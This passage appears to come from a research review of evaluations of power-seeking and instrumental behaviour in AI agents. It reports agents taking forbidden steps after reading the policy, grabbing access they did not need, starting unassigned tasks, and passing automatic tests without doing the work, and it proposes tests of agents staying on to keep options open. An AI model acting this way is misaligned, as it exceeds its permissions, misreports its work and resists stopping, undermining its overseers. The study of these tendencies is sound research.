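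In the first test, most agents avoided the forbidden step, but it was taken in 17.6 per cent of runs. This fits a mixture of instruction-following and a learned drive to finish the task, with the balance varying by model. Ignorance of the rules explains little, since in 69 of the 83 clear cases the agent had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limit before it acted.

The second test matters most for the theorems, which concern options that serve many goals, but it has the weakest data. The permitted but useless shortcut comes close to this test, and agents took it once in 210 runs. *SysAdmin* offers more cases, because its tasks let an agent gain extra access that it doesn't need. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of the 51 cases the judge reported, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. Many came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to start on later tasks in its queue before anyone had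 assigned them. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to hallucinated instructions, so error is a possible explanation alongside the other four. They checked only a sample of the other 2,749 tasks and assumed that the judge had missed no cases among them.

By contrast, cheating on the task itself was common in some models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 often produced files that passed the automatic tests without doing the work, and their average scores for this were about eleven and four times their power-seeking scores, respectively. Rewarding models for finishing tasks would encourage this behavior even if they had no preference for keeping options open.

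Existential framing changed almost nothing in *Instrumental Choices*, which counts against imitation as the main cause of instrumental behaviour in realistic tasks. Imitation could more easily explain the results of InstrumentalEval, because its scenarios are stories, some of which invite the model to consider covert steps. Qwen3 Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, still gave instrumental responses to at least 60 per cent of these scenarios when the prompt included an encouraging suffix.

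A stronger experiment would run action-based tasks like those in *Instrumental Choices* on successive training stages of one model, as Alparslan and colleagues did with written scenarios. If reward for finishing tasks causes the behaviour, the gap between the blocked and open versions should widen during reinforcement learning. The behaviour should already be present after pretraining, and vary with the style of the prompt, if imitation causes it.

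Neither result would show that the agent values the option for later use. To test that, researchers would need to include tasks that the agent completes by stopping or by giving up access, and the benefit of keeping the option would have to come many steps after the choice. An agent that learned only to finish tasks would stop when stopping completes the task, while an agent with a further goal that requires it to keep running would sometimes stay on, and would do so more often when staying on did more to advance that goal. If researchers could change the further goal by changing the training reward, and the agent then kept the option for most goals but gave it up for some, they would have evidence of the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli predicted.
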